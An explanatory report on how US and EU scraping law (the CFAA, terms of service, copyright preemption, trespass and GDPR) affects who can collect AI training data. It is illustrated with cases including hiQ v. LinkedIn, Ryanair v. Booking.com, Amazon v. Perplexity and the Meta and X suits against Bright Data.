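# How the law on scraping public web data shapes who can gather AI training data

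## How AI developers collect web data and which laws apply

AI developers train language models and image generators on very large collections of text, images, audio and video, much of it copied from public web pages. Public web data means content that anyone can see in a browser without an account or password, such as news articles, forum threads and government records. Crawling means automatically visiting web pages, link by link, and saving copies. Scraping means using a program to extract data from pages, such as the text and date of a forum post, and store it in a structured form. Lawyers and journalists often use "scraping" for both.

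No single law decides whether developers may collect web data. The law firm ZwillGen, in *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026), describes US scraping law as a mix of state and federal rules with no dedicated statute. Anti-hacking law, website terms, copyright, rules against breaking digital locks, privacy law and competition law each cover part of the question, and they affect different collectors differently. Search engines already visit most of the web, and social networks already store their users' posts. Start-ups and universities have neither advantage, and much of the debate about scraping is about whether the law widens that gap.

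### Four ways to obtain web data

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists four outside sources: OpenAI's own crawler, the free archive of the nonprofit Common Crawl, private datasets from third parties, and partnerships with companies that hold content.

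A crawler starts from a list of addresses, fetches each page, saves a copy, and adds the links on that page to the list. OpenAI runs a crawler called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives March 2024 to July 2026 as the collection period for Claude Opus 5. A crawler is not hard to write, but running one over billions of pages takes bandwidth, storage and staff. Site owners must also tolerate it, and they may block a crawler they do not recognise.

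Common Crawl collects web pages and gives them away, so developers don't each have to crawl the web themselves. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical monthly release, with 2.14 billion pages gathered in two weeks from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, separate website addresses). About a third of the pages were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The full captures take up 84.78 tebibytes compressed, while the plain-text version takes up 5.84 tebibytes and fits on one large hard disk. Anyone can download it. The November 2026 archive is slightly bigger, at 2.2 billion pages. Each release is only a sample of the web, and if a site blocks Common Crawl's crawler, it will be missing from the new data of every developer that relies on the archive.

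Scraping companies such as Bright Data collect and sell web data. Buyers avoid the technical work but not necessarily the legal risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that site owners have sued, or threatened to sue, buyers as well as scrapers, and advises buyers to make the seller cover any losses from unlawful scraping. OpenAI does not name the third parties that supply its private datasets, so it is unclear whether they include scraping companies.

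A developer can also license data from a data holder, a company that controls access to a large store of data, whether or not it owns the content. According to ZwillGen, Reddit says OpenAI and Google have both signed such deals with it. Licences can cover more than public pages. OpenAI says its partnerships may include non-public archives and metadata, and that it does not pursue them solely for data that is already public.

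Some developers also get training data from their own products. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data for its model Muse Spark, alongside crawled, licensed and third-party material. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the company trains on data from users of its products and that its crawlers also gather pages for its search indexes.

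Apertus, an open model from Swiss public research institutions, was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The summary reports that the training used no licences, private datasets or user data. Much of the text came from collections that others had made by filtering Common Crawl.

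These are all the developers' own accounts, and many give little detail. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 such summaries and graded most of them in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gives the latest Apertus summary an A+ for usefulness and the GPT-6 Astra summary a D+. It found no summary for 46 other models that it believes need one.

### Who can object

Suppose a woman explains on a public home-repair forum how she fixed her boiler, and names the plumber who had botched the job. If a developer copies her post, the forum, the woman who wrote it, and the plumber it describes might each object.

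Under a forum's usual terms of service (the contract a website says its visitors or account holders accept), a person who writes a post keeps her copyright and gives the platform a non-exclusive licence. The platform may store and display the post, and she can give anyone else the same permission. US law lets only a copyright owner or an exclusive licensee sue for infringement, so the forum cannot sue. Ropes & Gray give this as the reason Reddit made no copyright claim when it sued Anthropic in 2025. The writer could sue, but she would first have to register her copyright in the post, and few people do that.

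Platforms therefore turn to claims that do not depend on owning the content. All but the last row below are claims under US law.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Who can bring it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The scraper accepted the terms of service and broke them | The site |
| Trespass to chattels | The scraper interfered with the site's servers and caused harm | The site |
| Unjust enrichment | The scraper gained at the site's expense, and keeping the gain would be unjust | The site |
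| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law | The scraper entered a computer without authorization and caused a loss, usually of at least $5,000 | The site |
| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | The scraper got past a technical lock on copyrighted works | Anyone whom the bypass injures; sites and authors have both sued |
| Copyright infringement | The claimant owns a valid copyright and the scraper copied original parts of the work | The author or an exclusive licensee |
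| Data protection law, such as the EU's GDPR | The collector used personal data without a legal ground | The person described, or a regulator |

### From the server to the training set

A well-behaved crawler first requests robots.txt, a text file that lists crawlers by name and the paths each may or may not fetch. If a site's file lists GPTBot and disallows every path, OpenAI's crawler should not fetch any of the site's pages. A crawler that isn't named follows the entry marked with an asterisk, or may fetch everything if there is no such entry. The file can't block a crawler by itself. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 version of the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

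Because robots.txt identifies crawlers by name, a site owner has to know which crawlers exist to treat them differently. Anthropic, for example, follows a rule that names ClaudeBot even where the site's general setting for AI differs. An owner who allows a few well-known crawlers and uses an asterisk to block the rest also blocks every new crawler, perhaps without having considered them.

US law gives sites no specific claim against scrapers that ignore robots.txt. Sites cite the file mainly as evidence that a scraper knew it was unwelcome, though Ropes & Gray mention recent scholarship that would treat the file as the basis of a contract or as notice that can support a tort claim. The file can have more legal effect in the EU, where copyright law has a text and data mining exception that allows copying for automated analysis without permission. Rightholders can exclude their works from the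 general version of this exception by reserving their rights, or opting out, and developers commonly look for that opt-out in robots.txt. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers follow the file, though Anthropic adds "where appropriate".

An opt-out may also come years after the copying. The Swiss National AI Institute checked which sites were refusing common AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites from its older data, back to 2013. According to the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026), respecting opt-outs reduced the English data by 8% and the data in other languages by 4%. These figures measure only volume, and a blocked site may hold text that exists nowhere else.

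If the crawler fetches the post, the page will probably link to terms of service that forbid automated collection. US courts hesitate to enforce terms that a visitor supposedly accepts by browsing ("browsewrap"), unless the visitor knew or should have known about them. They generally enforce terms that a user accepted by ticking a box or pressing a button ("clickwrap"). Only the forum can sue on its terms, since the author and the plumber have no contract with the scraper. The forum's claim may still fail because of copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that duplicate or obstruct it. A federal judge in California dismissed a contract claim by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data on that ground.

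A developer that tries to copy a whole forum will soon hit a rate limit. The server counts the requests from each internet address and stops responding to an address that exceeds a threshold, so scrapers spread their requests over many addresses. Heavy traffic can support a claim for trespass to chattels, and Reddit alleges that Anthropic's scraping reduced the capacity of its servers. A crawler that sends requests slowly may cause no such harm.

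Bot detection is meant to let people in and keep programs out. A CAPTCHA gives the visitor a small puzzle to solve. Other systems run in the background, comparing a visitor's request rate and browser details with those of ordinary visitors, and block or challenge any that look unusual. Getting past these checks may breach Section 1201 if they count as access controls on copyrighted works. Google and Reddit argue that they do count, in separate lawsuits against SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results. Authors also sue under Section 1201, and ZwillGen lists suits by YouTube creators against Nvidia, Snap and Meta.

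The forum could also put the thread behind a login. The post then stops being public web data, and the CFAA becomes a serious threat to anyone who bypasses the password. The CFAA is probably not a serious threat to those who scrape pages open to everyone, given an appeals court's opinion in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. A scraper that opens an account has usually clicked to accept the forum's terms, which strengthens the forum's contract claim. However, search engines can no longer index a thread behind a login, so new readers do not find it.

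After a developer copies a page, software extracts the text, removes duplicates and junk, and may delete some personal details. Each copy made in this process is subject to the author's right to control reproduction of her work. In the United States, the developer's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research tool on Westlaw material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

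The plumber named in the post has no copyright in it and no contract with anyone who publishes, collects or uses it. If he lives in the EU, the GDPR still protects him, because his name is personal data even on a public page. The developer needs a legal ground for using it. It will rarely have his consent, so it is likely to claim legitimate interests, which requires balancing its purpose against his rights. The United States has no general federal data protection law.

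### What an early ruling decides

Many US rulings on scraping decide a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end the case before the parties have gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the judge grants the motion, the claim fails even on the plaintiff's own version of events, though the plaintiff can often file an amended one. If the judge denies it, the case continues, but the plaintiff has not yet proved anything. For example, if a court let Reddit's claims against Anthropic proceed, that would not establish that Anthropic had bypassed Reddit's controls.

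If a court denies a motion to dismiss, the two sides must then exchange documents and question witnesses. This is expensive, and a small defendant may settle before any court has found the facts. One trial judge's reading of a statute also doesn't bind other judges, so courts can reach different conclusions about the same conduct.

### Whom strict and loose rules favour

A rule against scraping would affect some developers more than others. Meta would keep the posts on Facebook and Instagram. Google would go on crawling for its search engine, and sites that depend on search traffic have a strong reason to let it in. OpenAI could buy more licences. A new company with none of these advantages would be left with Common Crawl, which holds less as more sites refuse its crawler. On this argument, a uniform rule protects the firms that are already large. Swift (2026) gives some historical support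 for this in *Snap, Nvidia scraping suits show how AI has transformed US scraping litigation*, noting that before generative AI, big platforms often used anti-hacking law to keep upstarts away from public data.

Apertus is evidence against the argument, since its makers assembled 17 trillion tokens while honouring opt-outs and without paying for licences. The strength of that evidence depends on how much text the large firms have, which they do not disclose. The top bracket for text on the Commission's form is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Swiss institute behind Apertus all fall into it, so a large firm could have ten times as much text as Apertus and still report the same bracket. Apertus also depended on Common Crawl, a nonprofit, and would have been much harder to build under a rule that stopped nonprofits from crawling.

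Publishers and authors, by contrast, worry that if anyone may scrape public text, the richest developers will gain most, because they can afford to train the largest models on it. A forum pays to serve the crawlers' requests, while a woman who posts there about her boiler gets nothing, and a chatbot that answers questions about boilers may draw readers away from her thread. Common Crawl, the resource that newcomers most depend on, also supplies the largest developers. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, which found that the archive held millions of paywalled articles and so let OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others train on them without paying the publishers. Common Crawl has called several of the magazine's claims "false and misleading".

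Whether strict or permissive scraping rules are the greater concern depends partly on what keeps new AI developers out of the market. If they lack text, strict rules entrench the incumbents. If they mainly lack computing power, free scraping helps them little but greatly benefits companies that could have paid for the text. Who gets paid also matters. When a developer licenses a forum's archive, it pays the forum, and the people who wrote the posts get a share only if the forum chooses to give them one. A strict rule could therefore raise a newcomer's costs without paying the people whose writing the developers want.

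## hiQ v. LinkedIn: whether scraping public pages is hacking

In May 2017, the professional networking site LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter to hiQ Labs, a small data analytics company in San Francisco. hiQ's software copied names, job titles, work histories and skills from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view. hiQ used the data to build two products for employers. One predicted which employees rival companies were likely to recruit, and the other summarised the skills of a workforce. LinkedIn warned that further scraping would violate several laws, including the CFAA.

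hiQ had no other source of data, so it sued LinkedIn in June 2017. It claimed tortious interference, meaning that LinkedIn was deliberately disrupting hiQ's contracts with its customers. LinkedIn answered that hiQ could not complain about losing access that federal anti-hacking law forbade in the first place. In August, Judge Edward Chen granted hiQ a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that required LinkedIn to let hiQ keep scraping public profiles until trial.

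LinkedIn appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and lost in 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of a new CFAA ruling, *Van Buren v. United States*. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ again in April 2022.

### What "without authorization" means

The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers almost every computer connected to the internet, and victims can sue under it, in addition to any criminal prosecution. It does not define "authorization". LinkedIn argued that its letter had withdrawn any permission hiQ had. On that reading, a data holder could make it a federal crime for a competitor to visit its public pages by sending the competitor a letter.

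*Van Buren* concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid password, but his department's policy allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his motive. It called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it. In a footnote, the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract or policy can too.

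In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit sorted computers into three kinds: those open to everyone, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. Only entering the third kind is access "without authorization". A public web page is the first kind, because its owner has "erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place".

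The judges reasoned partly from the word "authorization," which implies that people normally need permission to enter. Where everyone may enter by default, they reasoned, shutting out one visitor is a ban rather than a lack of authorization. They also relied on the statute's history, since Congress passed it to punish people who break into computers, and on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly.

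An AI developer's crawler requests the same public pages that a browser does, so the court's reasoning seems to cover it. The opinion is less clear about sites that try to screen out programs. In *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping*, on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman infers that robots.txt and cease-and-desist letters do not matter under the CFAA if the page is public. He could not tell whether blocking an internet address matters, although LinkedIn had tried that. He assumes that a CAPTCHA is not a gate, but notes that the judges did not address the point.

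### What hiQ won

The ruling upheld a preliminary injunction and did not decide who should win the case. A party seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it is likely to win. The Ninth Circuit requires less if refusing the order would hurt that party far more than granting it would hurt the other side. hiQ faced going out of business, so it needed to raise only "serious questions" about the merits. The judges found serious questions about hiQ's interference claim and about whether LinkedIn could use the CFAA to defeat it.

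The court also did not give anyone a general right to scrape. It said that sites could still bring other claims, such as trespass to chattels or breach of contract. Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who specialises in scraping, complained on Eric Goldman's blog that several news outlets had nevertheless reported that web scraping was now legal. Crocker (2022), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, headlined his article *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*, but reported more carefully in the text that the CFAA "likely does not bar" such scraping.

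### The "information monopolies" passage

Before granting a preliminary injunction, a court must also consider whether it would serve the public interest. The Ninth Circuit wrote that letting companies like LinkedIn decide, on any basis, who may collect and use data "risks the possible creation of information monopolies that would disserve the public interest".

The worry arose because LinkedIn did not own the data (members keep the rights to their profiles), already showed it to the public, and collected and used it too. Elsewhere in the opinion, the judges added that such a company might be competing unfairly under California law if it banned only its potential competitors from public data. Many forums and social networks also publish, collect and use data they don't own, which is why the court's worry resonates with people who think that scraping rules protect incumbents.

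It has little binding force, however. The judges were weighing the public interest in one injunction, and another court may weigh it differently on other facts. They did not define a market or find that LinkedIn had monopoly power. Judge Chen had already dismissed hiQ's "essential facilities" claim, which relied on an antitrust theory that a monopolist must share what its rivals cannot do without. The evidence dated from 2017, and the judges acknowledged that it might be out of date.

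The passage is also hard to reconcile with contract law. In April 2021, while the injunction was still in force, Judge Chen held that LinkedIn's contract claim, as pleaded, gave it a basis for seeking a permanent order against hiQ. McCarthy asked why an information monopoly would harm the public if LinkedIn created it with a CFAA letter, but not if LinkedIn did so with a contract. The Ninth Circuit did not answer this question. The trial judge who dismissed X's contract claim against Bright Data used the passage in his reasoning, but he was deciding whether copyright law preempted the claim.

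LinkedIn's main counterargument was privacy. It said that members with public profiles might still not want an employer to learn that they were preparing to leave. The judges were sceptical, partly because LinkedIn had its own commercial uses for the data. McCarthy largely welcomed the ruling but thought the court had done "some serious hand-waving" on privacy.

### How hiQ lost

hiQ had once been a LinkedIn user itself, and so had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, which prohibits scraping. In November 2022, Judge Chen ruled that hiQ had breached the agreement by scraping the site. hiQ had also paid contractors to check its data, and he found a further breach because they had used fake accounts to view profiles while logged in. He left for trial whether LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping by tolerating it for years. LinkedIn employees had attended hiQ's conferences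 as early as 2015.

The two companies ended the case before trial. In December 2022, they agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent order requiring it to stop scraping LinkedIn and destroy the data and software it had built from member profiles. hiQ also accepted liability under the CFAA, but only for using fake accounts to reach pages behind a password. An agreed judgment binds only the companies that sign it, so the Ninth Circuit's reading of the statute survived.

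hiQ therefore established an important principle for scrapers and lost its case. It is less clear that the law destroyed its business. In September 2021, LinkedIn alleged that hiQ had gone out of business three years earlier, and the Ninth Circuit did not resolve the dispute over whether it was still operating. If LinkedIn was right, hiQ closed about a year after the injunction guaranteed its access and about four years before the contract ruling. Customers may have been wary of a supplier whose only source of data was trying to cut it off, or they may simply not have wanted the product.

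The case shows how long a newcomer may have to wait for an answer. The lawsuit lasted more than five years and had over 250 docket entries by spring 2022. A writer on Eric Goldman's blog wondered who was still paying hiQ's lawyers.

hiQ could have avoided some of its trouble, since a crawler that stays on public pages needs no account, fake or real. When Meta sued Bright Data, a central question was whether a site's terms bind a scraper that is not using an account.

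### Behind a login: Ryanair v. Booking.com

The Irish airline Ryanair sued Booking.com and related travel sites in Delaware in 2020 for scraping its website and reselling its tickets. Delaware is outside the Ninth Circuit, so Judge William Bryson did not have to follow *hiQ*, but he reached the same conclusion about public pages. Anyone could look up Ryanair's flights and fares without permission, so scraping those pages was not access "without authorization".

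Ryanair's payment page was different, because a customer needed an account to reach it and Ryanair blocked some people from creating one. Judge Bryson held that accessing that page after a cease-and-desist letter could violate the CFAA. Ryanair's bot detection program, Shield, also screened visitors while they searched for flights and chose seats. Bryson did not treat those earlier pages as gated, which suggests that bot detection on a public page is not enough to make the CFAA apply, at least in his court.

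At a trial in July 2024, the jury found that Booking.com had induced another company to enter the password-protected part of the site. It awarded Ryanair $5,000. In January 2025 Judge Bryson overturned the verdict, because Ryanair had not proved that it lost the CFAA's minimum of $5,000 within one year. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V* (2025), goes through about $177,000 in claimed costs:

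| Cost to Ryanair | Claimed | Accepted, at most | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service staff | $112,000 | $0 | No evidence showed how much of their work concerned false customer details from Booking.com |
| Fees for the bookings database | $49,234 | $0 | Ryanair paid the same fee for every flight, however the customer booked it |
| Online identity checks | $9,912 | $0 | Ryanair charged customers for them |
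| Running Shield | $5,361.67 | $2,457.72 | Ryanair had no cost figures for half of the year |

The figure for Shield is small because Ryanair could claim only Booking.com's share. The judge accepted that 80% of Shield's costs related to the password-protected part of the site, and that Booking.com accounted for 2.8% of the bookings that travel sites made. If other courts count losses this way, a site that spends heavily on bot detection could still fail to reach $5,000 in losses against any one small scraper, but would have a better chance against a company that sends a large share of the unwanted traffic. This part of the CFAA may therefore pose less legal risk to small collectors than to large ones.

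No appeals court reviewed the 2025 decision, so it remains a single trial judge's view. Ryanair appealed in March, according to PacerMonitor (2025). In August, it agreed to let Booking.com and its sister sites resell its tickets, and it told Reuters that the deal ended all open litigation (Humphries, *Ryanair and Booking.com reach tickets deal after long legal dispute*). The Law Society Gazette's *Ryanair agrees deal with Booking.com owner* (2025) cites an Irish Independent report that both sides had agreed to drop the appeal.

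### Inside a user's account: Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI agent, the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon, and it works inside the user's password-protected account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026).

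Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law in November 2025. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that made Amazon's advertising less effective.

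Unlike the public profiles hiQ scraped, an Amazon account requires a login. Amazon and Perplexity disagreed over whose permission counts, the user's or Amazon's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company could violate the CFAA by entering Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that case in March 2026. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal.

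On August 4, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA. The panel held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the statute; the users had, with the Assistant as their tool. The panel did not decide whose permission counts. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

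Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the Ninth Circuit left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues before Judge Chesney, and the Assistant may keep shopping on Amazon in the meantime.

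The ruling is less helpful to a company that gathers training data with its own crawler, because no user directs the crawler or lends it an account. It could matter more to companies whose browsers load private pages for millions of users, if they wanted to keep what their agents collect. But the dispute was about shopping, and the decision on access does not settle whether Perplexity could train a model on the screenshots. ZwillGen points out that the panel also left open whether an AI developer might control its agent so closely that the developer itself has accessed the site. The panel did not rule out other legal theories either. Amazon says the Assistant broke its terms of service, so it could still rely on contract law, as LinkedIn did.

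## Meta and X against Bright Data: whether terms of service can forbid scraping

Bright Data, an Israeli scraping company, sells finished datasets and scraping software, and rents out a proxy network that routes requests through other parties' devices so that they come from many different internet addresses. In 2023, Meta and X each sued Bright Data in federal court in San Francisco for breaking their terms of service. Bright Data had both the money and the will to fight a large platform, which is rare among scrapers, as McCarthy (2025) points out in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*.

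### Meta's terms and the visitor without an account

Bright Data once had Facebook and Instagram accounts, which it used for advertising. In November 2022, Meta told the company to stop scraping and quoted its terms, which forbid collecting data "using automated means" without permission. Bright Data replied that it had closed its accounts and rejected the terms, and it kept scraping. Its products included a set of 615 million Instagram records, on sale for $860,000. Meta sued in January 2023.

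Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who had also handled *hiQ*, rejected Meta's contract claim a year later in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). He granted Bright Data summary judgment, which a judge can do before trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Meta could search its own systems and demand documents from Bright Data, yet it produced no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Meta did show that Bright Data's tools could get past CAPTCHAs, but Judge Chen said that defeating a test meant to exclude programs is different from getting past a password.

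He then had to decide whether Meta's terms covered scraping by someone who was logged out. The terms govern a person's "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and he concluded that only a logged-in account holder "uses" them. Visitors do not see the terms until they start to sign up. The terms describe personalised services that require an account and that users receive in exchange for seeing advertisements. Facebook told people on its help pages that "You have to create a Facebook account in order to use Facebook." The 2009 version of the terms had applied to visitors "whether or not you are a registered member of Facebook", but Meta had since removed that clause.

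Meta's opposing argument was reasonable, because the ban on automated collection does not mention logging in and every visitor uses Meta's servers by requesting a page. Judge Chen accepted that the wording was ambiguous, but California courts interpret ambiguous wording against whoever wrote the contract, especially when the other party could not negotiate its terms.

Meta also relied on a clause that kept parts of the Facebook terms, including the scraping ban, in force after a user deleted an account. Judge Chen thought Meta's reading of this clause absurd, because someone who opened an account for a few minutes would be barred for life from scraping that everyone else could do. He read the clause as preserving Meta's rights over what a user did while the account was open. Meta could still object, for example, if a user wrongly scraped data before closing the account and sold it later.

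Meta ended the lawsuit a month after the ruling, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's X Corp Loses Lawsuit Against Israeli Data-Scraping Company*. The decision helps developers that crawl public pages without logging in, even if they keep corporate accounts for marketing. But it interprets one company's contract, and 14 months earlier the same judge had found that hiQ breached LinkedIn's agreement by scraping. A platform can write terms that explicitly cover logged-out visitors, as Facebook did in 2009, but it must still show that those visitors agreed to them.

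### Accepting a contract by browsing

X's terms applied to anyone who registered for an account or merely viewed the site, and they banned "scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without X's written consent. X also sold subscriptions to its data through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data directly. It sued Bright Data in July 2023.

The judge in that case, William Alsup, was sceptical from the start. "You don't own the internet," he told X's lawyers at a hearing in January 2024, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. In May he dismissed the whole complaint, although he first held in his order, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), that X did have a contract with Bright Data.

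Under Ninth Circuit precedent, browsewrap terms bind a visitor who actually knows about them and keeps using the site. They bind other visitors only if the site displays them conspicuously and the visitor clearly signals agreement. Judge Alsup thought this rule should protect many visitors to X, but not Bright Data, which knew exactly what the terms said. It had agreed to them by continuing to scrape, even if it had closed its accounts and even though it denied agreeing.

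A site could use this reasoning to bind a particular scraper by sending it a copy of the terms. Large AI developers could hardly deny knowing that X forbids scraping, but a student writing their first scraping program might never have seen the rule.

### The three conflicts with copyright law

After finding that a contract existed, Judge Alsup divided X's claims into two groups: those about Bright Data's access to X's servers, and those about its copying and sale of data. The access claims failed in May because X had not described any harm. X's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the company did not know how much Bright Data was intruding. The judge noted that a scraper may burden a server less than a person does, since it may need only one file where a browser loads dozens.

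X's copying claims failed because copyright law preempted them. Judge Alsup relied on conflict preemption, which covers claims that obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, rather than express preemption, which covers state-law rights equivalent to copyright. He found that X's claims obstructed Congress's aims in three ways.

X has only a non-exclusive licence to the photographs its users post, so copyright law gives it no right to stop others from copying them. Its ban on scraping would let it stop them anyway, even when the photographer is happy for them to copy her work.

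The judge reasoned that X's terms would require people to get its permission, and often to pay, even when their copying was fair use. He did not decide whether Bright Data's copying was fair use. If the contract were enforceable, an AI developer could win a fair use case against every author on X and still lose to X for breach of contract.

Congress left some material in the public domain, free for everyone to copy. Likes, user names and very short comments are usually too unoriginal for copyright protection. X's terms would restrict copying this material too.

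X could have avoided part of the problem by taking ownership of its users' posts, or an exclusive licence to them. But that would have put at risk its protection under US law, which largely shields platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. Judge Alsup thought X wanted the benefits of owning the posts without the burdens, and wrote that X would create "its own private copyright system".

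He suggested that a state-law claim might survive if a platform brought it to protect its users' privacy, because copyright law does not exist to protect privacy. He did not think X had brought such a claim, since it was willing to let others copy the posts "so long as it gets paid".

The law firm Skadden (2024) said the ruling could significantly affect companies that rely on their terms to prohibit scraping. The ruling matters most to social networks and forums, which publish other people's work. A newspaper that owns its articles can sue for copyright infringement, so it needs a contract claim less.

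### How the server claim survived

Judge Alsup allowed X to try again, but its first new attempt failed because he disqualified its law firm, which had once advised Bright Data on a similar matter. With new lawyers, X proposed a much more detailed complaint. In November 2024 he accepted about half of it, letting the access claims proceed and again rejecting the copying claims (*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup 2024).

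| Claim by X | May 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trespass to chattels | Dismissed: no harm to servers described | Allowed |
| Fraudulent business acts under California law | Dismissed: no deception described | Allowed |
| Unfair business acts under California law | Dismissed: no supporting facts | Refused: no threat to competition described |
| Breach of contract, and inducing customers to breach, by accessing servers | Dismissed: no resulting damage described | Allowed |
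| Breach of contract, and inducing customers to breach, by copying and selling data | Dismissed: copyright preemption | Refused: copyright preemption |
| Misappropriation and unjust enrichment | Dismissed: copyright preemption | Refused: copyright preemption |
| CFAA, a similar California law, and Section 1201 | Not yet in the case | Added, with no ruling on their strength |

The main obstacle to the trespass claim was *Intel v. Hamidi*, a 2003 case about unwanted emails to Intel's staff. California's highest court held that using another's computer system without permission is trespass only if it impairs the system or deprives the owner of its use for a substantial time. Money the owner spends on keeping the intruder out does not count as harm. McCarthy recounts that after the decision, websites turned to the CFAA and contract law instead.

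X alleged that scrapers made up only 3% to 5% of its total traffic, but that this traffic was very uneven, reaching 10% to 20% of all traffic at some moments and 99% of requests at some locations on the site. X assigns particular kinds of request to particular servers, so a burst of requests for profile data can overload one group of servers while others are idle. Scrapers also request old or obscure posts that few people read. X keeps popular material in a cache, which its servers can reach quickly, but has to fetch the rest from slower and more expensive storage.

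X said these requests caused occasional server failures and a slow, "glitchy" service, and that it bought 10% to 20% more server capacity than it would otherwise need, at a cost of over $100 million a year. Bright Data objected that this was money spent on preventing harm, which *Intel* excludes, and that the new servers worked exactly as X intended. Judge Alsup disagreed, reasoning that scrapers had harmed the original servers by making them inadequate, and that the price of the extra capacity was a way of measuring that harm.

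The figures are X's own, and no court tested them. They cover all scrapers, not just Bright Data. Bright Data did not argue at this stage that its share was too small to matter, so the judge assumed a valid claim against scrapers in general was also valid against Bright Data. At trial, X would have needed evidence of how much of the damage Bright Data caused. Bright Data maintained that X did not spend "an extra penny" because of its requests, according to CTech's *Bright Data countersues Musk's X, accusing it of monopolizing public data access*.

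Trespass also requires unauthorised access. Bright Data argued that X had implicitly consented because Bright Data did only what Google's crawler does. X replied that it allows Google to crawl certain posts. Judge Alsup did not accept the comparison, because X had plausibly alleged that it withdrew any permission Bright Data had and that Bright Data knew this. A site can therefore let Google crawl it and still treat a newcomer's requests as trespass, provided the newcomer's traffic causes harm. The risk is greatest for a start-up that tries to catch up with Google by copying millions of posts quickly.

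The fraud claim also depended on scale. In May, the judge had seen nothing inherently deceptive about changing internet addresses, which ordinary people do whenever they switch from home broadband to a phone network. X now alleged that Bright Data rotated through millions of addresses specifically to defeat X's limits, and came back under new ones when X blocked it. X also said that most of its content had required a login since July 2023, and nobody could scrape as much as Bright Data promised without "legions of fake accounts". Bright Data denied using any accounts to scrape. The judge allowed the claim but warned that X might not be able to prove it.

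### What the access claims could recover

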